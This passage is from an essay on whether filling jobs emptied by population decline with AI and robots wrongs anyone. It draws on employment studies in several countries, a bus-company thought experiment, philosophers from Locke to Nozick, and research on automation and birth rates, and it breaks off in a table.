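Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the research, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data can't show how much.

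In France, too, the change has come through hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, writing for the Banque de France in October 2026, found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But the number of employees at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from the number at other firms, and fewer permanent contracts have been ending.

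This gives a more innocent explanation for part of the fall in hiring, since fewer jobs open up when fewer people leave. A young applicant who gets no offer because an older worker stayed has lost out to that worker rather than to AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still use it only modestly.

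Computer programming is harder to explain in this way. The French statistics office, Insee (2026), found signs that employment in the industry had turned downwards over two years in both France and the United States. The value of the industry's output was rising, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation. In both countries, the decline seems to have mostly affected young people entering the industry.

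### Shortages in care, AI in offices

Kelly's reassurance would be strongest if AI were good at the jobs that employers cannot fill, but at present it is good at few of them. Eggleston and colleagues cite official projections that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Nursing homes cannot send this work abroad, because residents need care in person. Many ageing countries also struggle to find nurses and builders, although a slump can quickly end such shortages. In South Korea, construction employment had been falling for more than a year by January 2026.

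Genre and Parpais (2026) reported that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in office support functions, based on a survey of some 7,000 firms. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reported that economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France found accounting, administrative and secretarial staff to be the workers most exposed to AI in France. Women hold about 63 per cent of the most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5 per cent of all jobs.

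Young people in South Korea are losing jobs in similar work. The Korea Times' *Young Korean workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs* (2026) reports that they held 191,000 fewer jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier, and that two sectors accounted for 51.3 per cent of the fall: information and communications (including programming) and professional services (including law and accounting). In earlier downturns, young people had lost jobs mainly in manufacturing and face-to-face services. In the United States, by contrast, employment of home health aides was steady or rising in the 2025 version of the Stanford research, according to Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*.

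Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a reason for this mismatch. Junior office staff rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from textbooks, and generative AI is good at using it. AI has more trouble reproducing tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A carer who turns a frail man in bed has to judge how he is lying, where it hurts and how much he can help, and also needs the strength to move him.

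Carers' preferences may also slow automation. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect tasks but worried about them taking over bathing, feeding and companionship. Robots can also create work, because someone has to maintain them and help residents use them.

A defender of the vacancy argument could reply that AI doesn't need to do care work. If it does the accounts, people who would have become accountants can work in nursing homes instead. Some of this may be happening in South Korea, where employment in health and social welfare has grown, though not nearly enough to make up for losses elsewhere. But then people are filling the vacancies while AI does jobs that many of them would have preferred. Kelly describes almost the reverse, with machines taking the work that people have left.

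The mismatch may not last. If robots learn to do most of a carer's work safely, they could fill posts that have been empty for years. Better office software could also keep more graduates out of office jobs.

### Telling a vacancy from an exclusion

None of these studies follows individual jobs to see whether an employer advertised them, who applied and what happened to the applicants. Without that information, four measurements would help show whether people have left a kind of work or employers are keeping them out.

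| Measurement | Sign that people have left | Sign that employers are keeping people out |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per opening | Few suitable people apply, even after a long search | Many people apply, or employers stop advertising |
| Wages offered | Pay rises but posts stay empty | Pay stays flat while openings disappear |
| Hiring by age | Youth hiring falls in line with the number of young people | Youth hiring falls faster than the number of young people |
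| Retention | Workers keep leaving, even when conditions are good | Workers stay, but few newcomers join them |

The most direct measure is the number of applicants per opening. By this measure, Japanese care work looks like a true shortage, with about twice as many job offers per applicant as the national average. But a firm that replaces retiring staff with software may never advertise their posts, so the measure would miss them. Advertisements can also overstate demand for workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

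Wages show whether an employer has really tried to find someone. In 2017 Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7 per cent more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. The government sets the price of publicly funded care, so a home cannot simply charge residents more to raise wages. A home may therefore have no applicants because of the price the government set, and nobody can tell how many people would apply if the wage were much higher.

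Data on hiring by age is useful only alongside population figures, as South Korea's falling youth share shows. Comparing young people in jobs exposed to AI with people of the same age in other jobs, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, also helps. If both groups shrink together, a smaller generation or a weak economy is a more likely cause than AI.

Some nursing and care jobs are vacant partly because they are so hard on the people who take them. Many of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left the country, for reasons that included language requirements, workplace culture and demanding conditions. In a government survey, 14.3 per cent of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. A lifting robot might fill such a job, or it might make the work bearable enough for a former carer to return. To find out which, researchers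 would need to record both staff numbers and hours worked before and after the robot arrives.

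## Who has a claim to a role that nobody holds?

Two more versions of the bus company case show how living people can have claims that bear on an empty role. In the silent case, four of the ten drivers retire when they want to, and the company automates their routes without advertising the jobs. In the low-pay case, four drivers retire and the company advertises the jobs at a wage so low that nobody applies, then automates the routes. Both cases end as the retirement case did, with six drivers, four automated routes and nobody dismissed. But in the silent case the sixteen-year-old never learns about the jobs, and in the low-pay case a dozen people in the town might have applied if the wage had been a few dollars higher.

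Some of these people might want the post itself. Others might want only a fair chance at it, for example through an honest advertisement and a decision on merit. Still others might accept that a machine will drive the bus but want a share of the money it makes.

### Shortages depend on pay and conditions

Econlib's *There Is No Shortage of Labor* points out that an employer who complains of a labour shortage usually means that it cannot get as many workers as it wants at the current pay and does not find it worthwhile to pay more. A shortage therefore exists only at a given wage and under given conditions. Suppose a bus company needs four drivers, and nobody in the town will do the job for $20 an hour, but four people would do it for $28. If a driverless system costs the equivalent of $25 an hour, the company has a good business reason to buy it. But it would be choosing the cheaper of two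 ways to run the routes, so it could not truthfully say that nobody was left to drive them.

Something similar happened in Boston. In 2023, one in five budgeted bus driver posts at the MBTA, the city's transit agency, was vacant, and the agency cut its timetable several times, according to Streetsblog Mass' *The T's Bus Driver Shortage Is Easing* (2025). That summer, a new contract raised starting pay by about $8, to $30 an hour. It also let new drivers work full time immediately. Before then, they could work only 30 hours a week for their first three to six months, according to Streetsblog Mass' *Commonwealth, Carmen's Union Poised to Adopt New Labor Deal* (2023).

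Applications rose by 450 per cent, but Streetsblog Mass' *The T's Bus Driver Shortage Persists In Spite of New Labor Contract* (2024) reported that by January the agency had only two more active drivers than in August. Streetsblog Mass' *MBTA Is Finally Showing Progress on Bus Operator Hiring* (2024) attributes this to bottlenecks in training. Anyone who judged the pay rise by its first six months would have thought it had failed, but by July 2025 the agency had added more than 200 drivers. If it had bought driverless buses in early 2023, it could have pointed out that a fifth of its posts were vacant, and few people would have guessed how many drivers it could find.

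Population decline can still matter. The MBTA's general manager, Phillip Eng, said the new pay made the agency comparable to the industries it was competing against, so some of its new drivers may have left other employers short. Econlib's *Labor Shortages* criticises economists who explain shortages by the retirement of the baby boomers, and argues that low pay is the whole cause. That is a fair reply to one employer, but the situation is different across a whole country. Higher pay will bring some people back from retirement or into work for the first time, but beyond a certain point it mostly moves workers from one employer to another. If a generation is small enough, some work will go undone at any price customers are willing to pay. A country can therefore have too few people for all its work, though no single vacancy proves it.

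Some writers think that bad pay and conditions are a reason to automate. TriplePundit, a business news site, argues that robots should take over hard-to-fill jobs as the population shrinks, starting with the most miserable ones. It quotes a finance professor who says these jobs tend to have long, inflexible hours and poor pay. It also calls for a universal basic income and free training, so it does not simply abandon the people who might have done this work. But like Huang's remark about work that people decided not to do, the argument assumes that people who turn down a job's terms don't want the work itself, whereas Boston's applicants did not object to driving buses.

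### Cutting jobs without dismissing anyone

The silent case is a small example of attrition, which can shrink a workforce quickly. A firm that loses 5 per cent of its staff each year and replaces none of them will halve in size in about fourteen years.

American employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026 and cited AI for 38,579 of them, according to Basic Income Earth Network's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026). Such counts can miss attrition, where jobs are left unfilled after workers leave, and the people who would have applied for those jobs can miss it too. A dismissed driver knows what she lost and when, but a would-be applicant can't know whether she would have been hired. The applicant's complaint may still be justified, even though this makes it hard to prove.

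The World Economic Forum's *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market*, written from the viewpoint of the recruitment firm Recruit, is more optimistic. It argues that mass unemployment is unlikely in ageing countries because fewer new workers are entering the labour force. In South Korea, however, population decline seems to explain only about half of the fall in young people's share of new hires. The article also attributes the scarcity of workers partly to stricter immigration policies.

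### The employer's reply

An employer can reply that it has no duty to create or keep a job for anyone. A café owner who retires and closes the café does not wrong the students who hoped to wait tables there, and a family that buys a dishwasher does not wrong the person it might have hired to wash up. The bus company could have stopped running the four routes. It seems odd to say that it owes the town's would-be drivers more because it found a way to keep the buses going.

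The philosopher Robert Nozick offers a general argument on the employer's side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his example, in which a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up much richer than the others, but everyone spent their own money as they wished. Nozick asked how a transfer between two people could give a third person a claim if that person had no claim on what the two owned before. If the bus company buys driverless buses with its own money, the sixteen-year-old seems to be in that third person's position.

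John Rawls, whose theory of justice Nozick was attacking, replied that principles of justice apply to a society's basic rules rather than to each exchange. If everyone knows the tax rules in advance, taxing Chamberlain's earnings takes away nothing the rules had promised him. On this view, the sixteen-year-old is asking for rules under which some of the gains from automation reach people like her, not for the company's purchase to be cancelled. Nozick's defenders can answer that a government trying to maintain a particular distribution must keep changing its rules, and so will upset people's plans. This is a serious objection to some tax systems, but a stable, predictable tax largely avoids it.

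The employer's reply is therefore a good answer to a claim to the post, but a weaker answer to a claim to a share. It also has exceptions. In the low-pay case, the company may have done nothing wrong if it offered low pay because fares could not cover more. But if it chose the wage so that it could show the town council that nobody had applied, it deceived the council and denied would-be drivers a fair chance. And if the town pays for the buses, its residents may decide to spend some of their money on training and hiring drivers.

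### Young people looking for a first job

The sixteen-year-old has no claim to any particular one of these four routes, because even if the company had advertised, someone else might have been a better driver. She has a stronger claim to a fair chance, but fair-hiring rules usually govern how an employer chooses among applicants and barely address employers that aren't hiring.

That problem is small if one company automates but large if most of them do. Each employer can truthfully say it owes nobody a job, while no one will give the town's school-leavers their first one. Their claim to some reasonable way into working life, like the right to work, is better directed at the government, which can pay for apprenticeships or give firms a reason to keep some entry-level jobs.

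Money would meet only part of this claim. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four goods that people can get from work besides pay: excellence at something, a contribution to society, community and recognition. Big Think notes that if work were valuable only for the income, a universal basic income could fully make up for losing the chance to do it. But many jobs provide little of these other goods. *Good Jobs* (Cohen 2020) opens with Nora Watson, a worker who told the interviewer Studs Terkel that "jobs are not big enough for people". A young person who misses out on a dull job with no prospects may need little besides the money, but one who misses out on a trade may lose much more.

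### Migrants who would come if admitted

The economist Lant Pritchett thinks that rich countries are automating to solve a labour shortage that exists only inside their borders. In EconoFact's *Automation or (Immigrant) Labor?* (2023), he says that labour is abundant globally and that admitting more immigrants would be far more efficient than inventing machines to replace the missing workers. Brookings' *People over robots* summarises his view that automation is a choice employers make in labour markets distorted by limits on immigration.

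Pritchett (2026) reports in *Global Labor* that, under standard projections, Africa will have 800 million more people of working age by 2050, accounting for 80 per cent of the world's net growth in that age group. The most productive countries will have fewer native-born workers. He estimates that letting people move between Africa and these countries could produce gains in the trillions of dollars.

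A nurse in Ghana who would like to work in a Japanese care home can hardly make a claim against the home, which cannot lawfully employ her without a visa. Her complaint is against the Japanese government, and whether it is a good one depends on whether people have a right to move freely across borders. Those who believe in such a right will say that Japan denies her a fair chance at the job. Others think that citizens may decide whom to admit, as members of a club may. On that view Japan need not let her in, but it would have to defend preferring a machine to an immigrant, since it can't say that nobody was available.

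She is also badly placed to claim a share, because a basic income in Japan would probably go to people who live there. She may even lose out on work at home. Pritchett argues in *Why are geniuses destroying jobs in Uganda?* that engineers develop labour-saving machines to suit the wages and worker shortages of rich countries, and that these machines then destroy jobs all over the world. A machine that fills a vacancy in a rich country may therefore displace someone in Uganda, where about three-quarters of people are under 30 and finding work for them is one of the country's hardest problems.

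### People who left because of pay or hours

Former drivers are in a different position, because they once had the job and gave it up. Someone who quit for better pay at a warehouse has no claim to her old route. The company did not break a promise to her, and she may be happy where she is.

Why she left matters, though. If the company had withheld her overtime pay or made her drive with faulty brakes, it would have pushed her out, and her complaint would be much like a dismissed driver's. Many cases fall in between. Boston's old 30-hour limit broke no promise, but it must have put off people who needed a full wage. They have no right to longer hours, but they give us a reason to doubt an employer who says that nobody wanted the work. It would be reasonable for the employer to ask them, before buying a machine, what would bring them back.

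### A share of what the machine produces

Even if people who want a post rarely have a claim to it, they may have a claim to part of what it pays. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues for this from the scarcity of jobs. Suppose a job pays $28 an hour and enough people would do it for $22. Whoever gets it receives $6 an hour more than the employer needed to pay, and Van Parijs calls this excess an employment rent. In *Jobs as Gifts*, Birnbaum (2012) explains that Van Parijs counts these rents among the resources to which everyone has an equal claim, and relies heavily on them to justify the highest basic income a society can sustain.

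Van Parijs's argument needs a further step to cover automation, because a driverless bus earns no wage. If the bus costs the equivalent of $20 an hour, the company saves $8, and some of that saving is the rent that a driver used to receive. A supporter of Van Parijs could argue that the company had no right to keep that rent. This works best in the silent case, if many people would have applied. In the retirement case, where the vacancy argument is strongest, nobody applied even at good pay, so the job carried no rent and would-be drivers need some other argument for a share.

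People also disagree about whether a share is enough. In *The Right to Work and Basic Income Guarantees*, Harvey (2005) asks whether the two goals compete or support each other. He traces the movement for a basic income partly to lost faith that markets can provide decent jobs for everyone who needs one. Someone who still has that faith, or who thinks the government can create the jobs, may see a basic income as a way of paying people to accept exclusion.

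### Locke and "enough and as good"

Philosophers have long discussed when someone may take a thing that nobody owns. The English philosopher John Locke thought that the earth at first belonged to everyone in common, and that people could make parts of it their own by working on them. Someone who gathered acorns or ploughed a field did not need everyone else's permission, at least where there was "enough, and as good" left for others. Locke compared this to drinking from a river, where even a long drink injures nobody because the next person still has the whole river left.

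A company that automates four bus routes in a city with hundreds of driving jobs leaves most of those jobs for other people, but one that automates the last jobs open to school-leavers in a remote town leaves them no work there.

The comparison is imperfect because jobs, unlike acorns, have to be created. Someone had to plan the routes, buy the buses and attract passengers. Public offices are more like land that a community keeps in common by law. Locke noted that nobody may fence off part of such land without the other commoners' consent. When a judge retires, the vacant seat still belongs to the public, so neither a software company nor a minister may decide alone what to do with it.

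Locke's condition also needs a baseline, a situation to compare with the one after the taking. Kogelmann (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, says most philosophers think a theory of property needs a condition like Locke's, but quotes G. A. Cohen's warning that they will disagree about what counts as making someone worse off.

Nozick's baseline for judging appropriation is low. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, people can complain only if an appropriation leaves them worse off overall than they would have been if natural resources had stayed in common, which hardly anyone in a rich country could show. He also measured losses in terms of welfare and allowed compensation, so cheaper goods could make up for a career that someone never got to start.

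*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a chapter in defence of social anarchism, objects that the benefits of a whole system can't justify each act within it. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life, and during the operation a nurse puts a small metal ball in the patient's chest for no reason. The patient is better off than without the operation, but that doesn't excuse the nurse. The chapter instead compares each taking with a world in which the taker had never existed. This standard is so strict that almost nobody could come to own land or other natural resources.

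For jobs, the same standard can favour the employer. Without the bus company, the town might have had no buses, and so no driving jobs. The sixteen-year-old would be worse off only if some other firm would have run the routes and hired her. She could propose a different baseline, in which the company exists and gives her the job. She is clearly worse off than that, but to use that baseline she has to assume that she should have had the job, which is the point in dispute.

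Locke's condition therefore gives little support to a claim to a particular post, but more to a claim for compensation when opportunities run out across a whole town or trade. Blincoe argues that even under Nozick's lenient version of the condition, either the state must tax and redistribute enough to guarantee people a compensating level of welfare, or the existing system of property fails to meet the condition.

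### John Winthrop and the emptied land

English colonists in New England used a similar argument about land decades before Locke. In 1629, John Winthrop, later governor of the Massachusetts Bay Colony, listed objections to the settlement and answered them in *Reasons to Be Considered, and Objections with Answers*. One objection was that other people had long possessed the land. Winthrop replied that the native people did not enclose land or keep cattle, and so had only a "natural right" to it. If the colonists left them enough for their use, they could lawfully take the rest, "there being more then enough for them and vs". He added that God had killed so many of them with a plague that few inhabitants were left.

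Five years later, smallpox had killed most of the native people for 300 miles around. Winthrop wrote in *John Winthrop to Sir Simonds D'Ewes* that God had thereby "cleered our title to this place". Fewer than fifty native people survived nearby, and they had put themselves under the colonists' protection and accepted limits on where they could live. When rival settlers claimed land they had bought from native people, Winthrop answered in *John Winthrop to John Wheelwright* that his colony had taken it as *vacuum domicilium*, or vacant land, and that the purchase was invalid. He admitted that the colony itself had sometimes paid native people for land, partly to satisfy colonists who doubted his argument.

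Winthrop's reasoning included a condition much like Locke's, but the colonists decided for themselves how much land was enough and which uses of land gave people a claim to it. Hunting did not count, so they could treat a forest full of hunters as vacant. An employer who sets the wage and then reports that nobody wants the job has a similar power to define a role as empty, though on a far smaller scale.

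Europeans had also helped to empty the land. Buckingham (2012) argues in *Saints, “Savages,” and Smallpox* that the region had many native inhabitants in the early seventeenth century, who were happy to trade with Europeans but stopped them from settling permanently. Epidemics of European infections began in 1616. Historians still disagree about what the first disease was, but Booss (2019) concludes in *Survival of the Pilgrims* that it forced the Wampanoag leader Massasoit into a treaty with the newcomers, and that the Pilgrims might not have survived without the epidemic.

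The analogy has limits. A would-be driver loses a chance at a job, which is far less than the Wampanoag lost when their families died and much of their homeland was then taken. Falling birth rates kill nobody, and people who were never born leave no survivors whose land someone could take. The Pilgrims didn't bring the first epidemic, which struck before they landed in 1620, but an employer may have played a more direct part in emptying a role. If a bus company holds down wages and cuts hours for ten years until its drivers leave, it can't fairly claim it had no part in the vacancies.

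## Does automation help cause the population decline?

The vacancy argument starts with jobs that population decline has already emptied and does not address why people had so few children. If automation has helped lower birth rates, it has also helped create the vacancies that machines then fill. For example, a couple might decide against having a child in 2026 because one of them lost a job to a machine, and that decision might leave a job empty in 2046. In that case, a machine displaced someone twenty years before the vacancy appeared.

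Low birth rates encourage firms to automate, but the evidence that automation lowers birth rates is weaker and more mixed.

### Robots and American families

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, compared 741 American commuting zones between 2005 and 2016. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots based on which industries its residents had worked in decades earlier and how many robots those industries later installed nationwide. A zone full of car plants counts as more exposed than a zone full of offices. An economic boom could affect both robot adoption and births, so they used robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument, since robots in Europe should have no direct effect on American families.

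Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher (1.9 robots per 1,000 workers), births within marriage were 12 per cent lower and births outside marriage were 15 per cent higher. Total fertility did not change. Men's incomes fell by 5.8 per cent and women's by much less, while divorce and cohabitation rose by about a tenth. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the fall in men's earnings made marriage less attractive to women.

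This is causal evidence, provided that heavily exposed zones were not already changing for other reasons. The results held up when the researchers left out the electronics industry and allowed for competition from Chinese imports. But robots seem to have changed the kind of family children were born into more than the number of children. The estimate for total births is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of roughly 7 per cent. The economist Alícia Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, adds that when men's jobs disappeared in the past, a rise in teenage births sometimes made up for the fall in other births. She thinks this is less likely now that far fewer teenagers have children.

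### Small effects in Europe

*Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) applied a similar method to regions of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Robots had a statistically detectable effect on total fertility only in Italy, and only by a lenient standard. Ten more robots per 10,000 workers lowered total fertility there by about 0.012 births per woman. Six of the 35 main estimates, which cover different countries and age groups, met that standard, while chance alone might produce three or four.

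The pattern is clearer within Germany, where robots lowered births in regions that relied heavily on manufacturing or had few highly educated people. In Czechia and Poland, births to women in their late thirties rose slightly, perhaps because robots replace fewer workers where wages are low. Matysiak and colleagues concluded that robots were not the main reason European birth rates fell after the 2008 financial crisis.

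Regional averages can hide opposite effects on different people. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) therefore used Swedish population registers to follow individuals aged 18 to 45 from 1994 to 2017. When robot use in their industry was one standard deviation higher, men with only a basic education were 6 per cent less likely to become fathers in any given period, and men with a university education were 5 per cent more likely. Men with only a basic education also divorced more often, and university-educated men divorced less often. Results were similar when robot adoption in Finland was used as an instrument.

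The effects were larger for people out of work whose last job had been in a heavily robotised industry. Women in this group were 10 per cent less likely to have a first child, and men 9 per cent less likely. The registers don't show whether any of them lost a job to a robot, so this result is weaker evidence about cause.

Sweden's fertility rate fell 28 per cent, from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024. Automation's effects can't explain much of that drop, because they are only a few per cent, are limited to some industries and partly cancel out. Robots can't have started the wider decline either. *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) reports that birth rates in the United States and Europe have been below replacement since the mid-1970s, and most American industrial robots arrived after 1990.

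### AI, insecure work and chatbots

All these data end by 2017, before generative AI, which affects office workers more than factory workers. The case that AI lowers births still depends on combining two separate findings: that insecure work discourages people from having children, and that AI makes work less secure.

The claim that economic insecurity discourages people from having children has good support. The University of Padua's *Few children?* describes an experiment in four countries in which people compared pairs of hypothetical couples and said which would decide to have a child. Stable income and housing were among the most important factors. The experiment shows what influences people's judgments about hypothetical couples, but real couples may behave differently. Career worries also matter, apart from the immediate loss of money. PsyPost's *New study reveals how male and female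 job loss disrupts family planning*, on research in Norway, notes that fears about long-term career prospects can persist even where the state replaces part of a lost income.

Evidence for the second is growing. The Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* cites a Deutsche Bank finding that 24 per cent of workers under 35 were deeply concerned about losing their jobs to AI, compared with 10 per cent of those over 55. Leutenegger (2026), in *Swiss birth rate hits all-time low as new challenge looms*, suggests that couples who already put off children in hard times now also fear that AI will make people superfluous.

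These two findings make it reasonable to guess that AI lowers births, but the question isn't settled. In South Korea, births have risen quickly in 2026 even though youth employment has kept falling. Many of the new parents there are in their thirties and may have settled into work before AI arrived, so any effect on people now in their twenties could take ten years to appear.

Companion chatbots, which offer users conversation and affection, might lower births in a different way. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, leaves open whether they will draw many young people away from dating, but finds it hard to imagine that they will do anything except lower births. He compares AI with television and smartphones, and AFP's *Killing the mood* (2026) reports on new American studies that name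 the smartphone as a key cause of falling births. In a podcast recorded with Rodriguez in September 2025, Rob Wiblin said that the share of Europeans aged 25 to 35 with a partner had also fallen, from 67 per cent in 1990 to 53.5 per cent. Most of that fall must have happened before companion chatbots existed. Hess's predictions are still speculation, as he says himself.

### How machines could make children easier to have

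Machines might also raise birth rates. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which households choose how many children to have and each child takes up some of the parents' time. In the model, better AI raises wages, and richer households have slightly more children. The result reverses if AI can replace workers very easily, which Yango considers implausible based on existing estimates. But much of the evidence behind those estimates comes from robots and earlier kinds of automation, so they are less reliable for AI that can do most of a junior accountant's job.

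Time may matter more than money in decisions about having children. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, asked American women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting change in their working arrangements would affect their plans. Being able to work from home raised the number of children they planned by 0.15, and losing that option lowered it by 0.10. In separate data on actual births, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of job advertisements offering home working went with a 4.5 per cent rise in births among women in that occupation and state. This is a correlation, but it fits the women's answers. AI could therefore raise births if it gives people more time, but it could also lower them, because many of the office jobs most exposed to it can be done from home.

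Help with housework would free up time as well. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI experts in Japan and the United Kingdom estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on domestic tasks. They expected more help with housework (44 per cent) than with caring for people (28 per cent), so parents might get help with laundry long before they get help with night feeds. AI may also make fertility treatment more successful. But Adserà also points to research suggesting that people sometimes work longer hours when AI makes their jobs more productive.

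Kelly's prediction that machines will free people from most productive work is therefore in tension with his prediction that population will keep falling to zero. If people had secure incomes and far more free time, some of them might use it to raise children. Wiblin doubts that money would raise birth rates much, since people in rich countries have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did. Kearney and Levine (2025) reach a similar view in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attributing the decline mainly to "shifting priorities", with parenthood less central to adult life than it used to be.

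### Children people wanted and did not have

If Kearney and Levine are right about everyone, most people are having about as many children as they want, so few living people have grounds to complain about low birth rates. Surveys suggest that many people, but far from all, are having about as many children as they want.

The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), the UN's agency for reproductive health, surveyed 14,000 adults for its 2025 report on fertility. According to Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller* (2026), one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and cost, insecure work and fear of the future were more common obstacles than not wanting to be a parent. A later UNFPA survey covered more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Global Issues' *Young people value partnership and parenthood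 but barriers block their dreams* (2026) reports that it also attributed falling fertility to economic and housing constraints rather than a rejection of family life. Everyone in that survey had internet access, so it may have missed some of the poorest people. Caixin's *全球多数青年有婚育理想，为何年近40才生儿育女？* (2026) reports a UN finding that more than 70 per cent of young people said economic insecurity was an obstacle to having children.

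Some figures overstate the gap between how many children people want and how many they have. The Washington Examiner compares the ideal family size in a 2023 Gallup poll of Americans, 2.7 children, with an American fertility rate of 1.6, and concludes that women are each having a full child fewer than they want. But someone can think three children is ideal for a family and want only one, and a single year's fertility rate can understate how many children women will eventually have.

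People also miss out on having children for reasons other than money. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, lists age, health, infertility, unstable relationships and gender norms among the barriers. Goldin emphasises a mismatch between the sexes, in which some women with careers have no children, or wait too long to have them, because they doubt that men will give up traditional roles.

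UNFPA's figure of one in five means that many living people may have a complaint, but resolving it would not end population decline. If each person in that fifth had one more child than they now expect, average fertility would rise by about 0.2, taking a country like Sweden from 1.43 to 1.63. Even two more children each would leave Sweden below replacement.

### Causing a vacancy, foreseeing it and failing to prevent it

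Suppose Ana and Tom have one child and want another. Tom loses his job at a car plant to a robot and finds only temporary work, so they give up on the second child. In 2046, a care home near them can't fill a post and buys a robot. A child who was never born has no complaint, whatever the reason, so showing that automation lowers births doesn't weaken the vacancy argument's premise about the never-born.

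Ana and Tom are alive, though, and they have lost the chance of a second child, which may matter more to them than the job did. It is harder to say whether anyone wronged them. Nobody owes them a second child, and a richer family that outbid them for the only house with a spare bedroom would not have wronged them. Their complaint has to rest on how someone treated them, so the intentions of the people responsible matter.

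A ministry might want machines to do most of the country's work, expect young workers to resist, and cut childcare so that there will be fewer of them. Ana and Tom would have a strong complaint against it, because it set out to stop people like them from having children they wanted. Few governments are likely to do this, although some writers propose ending humanity on purpose.

The car company, by contrast, bought robots to cut costs. Its plan would have worked just as well if every dismissed worker had gone on to have four children, which is a good sign that any fall in births was a side effect and not the aim. Many philosophers think it is worse to aim at a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. But a company that foresees a harm still has a reason to reduce it if it can do so at reasonable cost, for example by retraining Tom or giving the couple enough notice to plan. On present evidence,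 a German or Swedish manufacturer could expect some of its less educated workers to have fewer children, but it could not expect its robots to shrink the national population noticeably.

A government that merely fails to prevent the loss did not take Tom's job, so its responsibility depends on what it owes its citizens and what helping would cost. Wiblin, who says he is no expert, estimates that countries willing to spend a couple of per cent of national income can raise fertility by 0.2 or 0.3 children per woman. That is about the size of the gap in UNFPA's survey, though the extra children would not all be born to the people who missed out. Raising fertility is expensive because governments can't tell which children parents would have had anyway, so going from 1.5 to 1.6 means paying for sixteen children to get one more. A government could reasonably decide that it can't afford this, but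 that would be harder to justify if automation had made the country much richer.

Someone who hoped for a family but spent their twenties talking to a chatbot designed to keep them talking may have a complaint against the company that made it, much as gamblers may against a casino that targets addicts. This does not apply to people who prefer a chatbot to dating and are content, because they have lost nothing they wanted.

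None of these complaints is against the care home, which did not empty the post in 2046 and could not give Ana and Tom their second child by leaving it empty. The vacancy argument can therefore justify filling a role even when someone else acted wrongly in emptying it. It fails when the same organisation did both, as when a government neglects families for twenty years and then justifies buying machines by citing the shortage of young people.

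### Would governments still support families?

Governments help parents partly because their children will grow up to work and pay taxes. If machines could do the work and their owners could pay the taxes, that reason would weaken. Wiblin similarly calls the likely fall in numbers a population crash, but says "I actually don't worry about this at all", because he expects AI to replace people in the economy within decades. A finance minister who thought the same might see childcare funding as easy to cut. Fewer births would then leave more jobs for machines to fill, which would make the next cut easier to justify.

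For now this is conjecture, and some people draw the opposite conclusion from AI. James Liang, the executive chairman of the Chinese travel company Ctrip, argues in Caixin Global's *AI Will Worsen Life for China's Young People* (2025) that AI is damaging young people's prospects, and calls for childbirth subsidies. The Washington Examiner article argues for a "baby bonus" on similar grounds. Singapore, which has one of the world's highest densities of industrial robots, is among the countries Wiblin mentions as having tried to raise their birth rates. But industrial robots have never come close to removing the need for workers, so Singapore's record may not predict what governments would do if AI did.

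Whether automation contributes to population decline depends largely on why a government supports families. A government that funds nurseries only to secure future taxpayers has no reason to keep them open once it can tax machines instead. But if it funds them because people like Ana and Tom want children and struggle to afford them, that reason remains after automation, and the money automation brings in could pay for more nurseries.

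## Can living people lose out if every role was empty when a machine took it?

Suppose nobody in a country has any of the complaints described so far. Workers retire when they want to, employers advertise every post at good pay, and couples have as many children as they want. Machines take only the roles nobody applies for. Living people could still lose something over time, and simple arithmetic shows how large the change could be.

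### A hundred roles over four generations

Suppose 100 people hold 100 roles, and the number of roles stays fixed. Women have 0.84 children each, close to South Korea's recent rates. Replacement level is 2.1, so each generation is 0.4 times the size of the last. Machines fill the remaining roles.

| Generation | Roles people fill | Roles machines fill | Machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 0 |
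| Second | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
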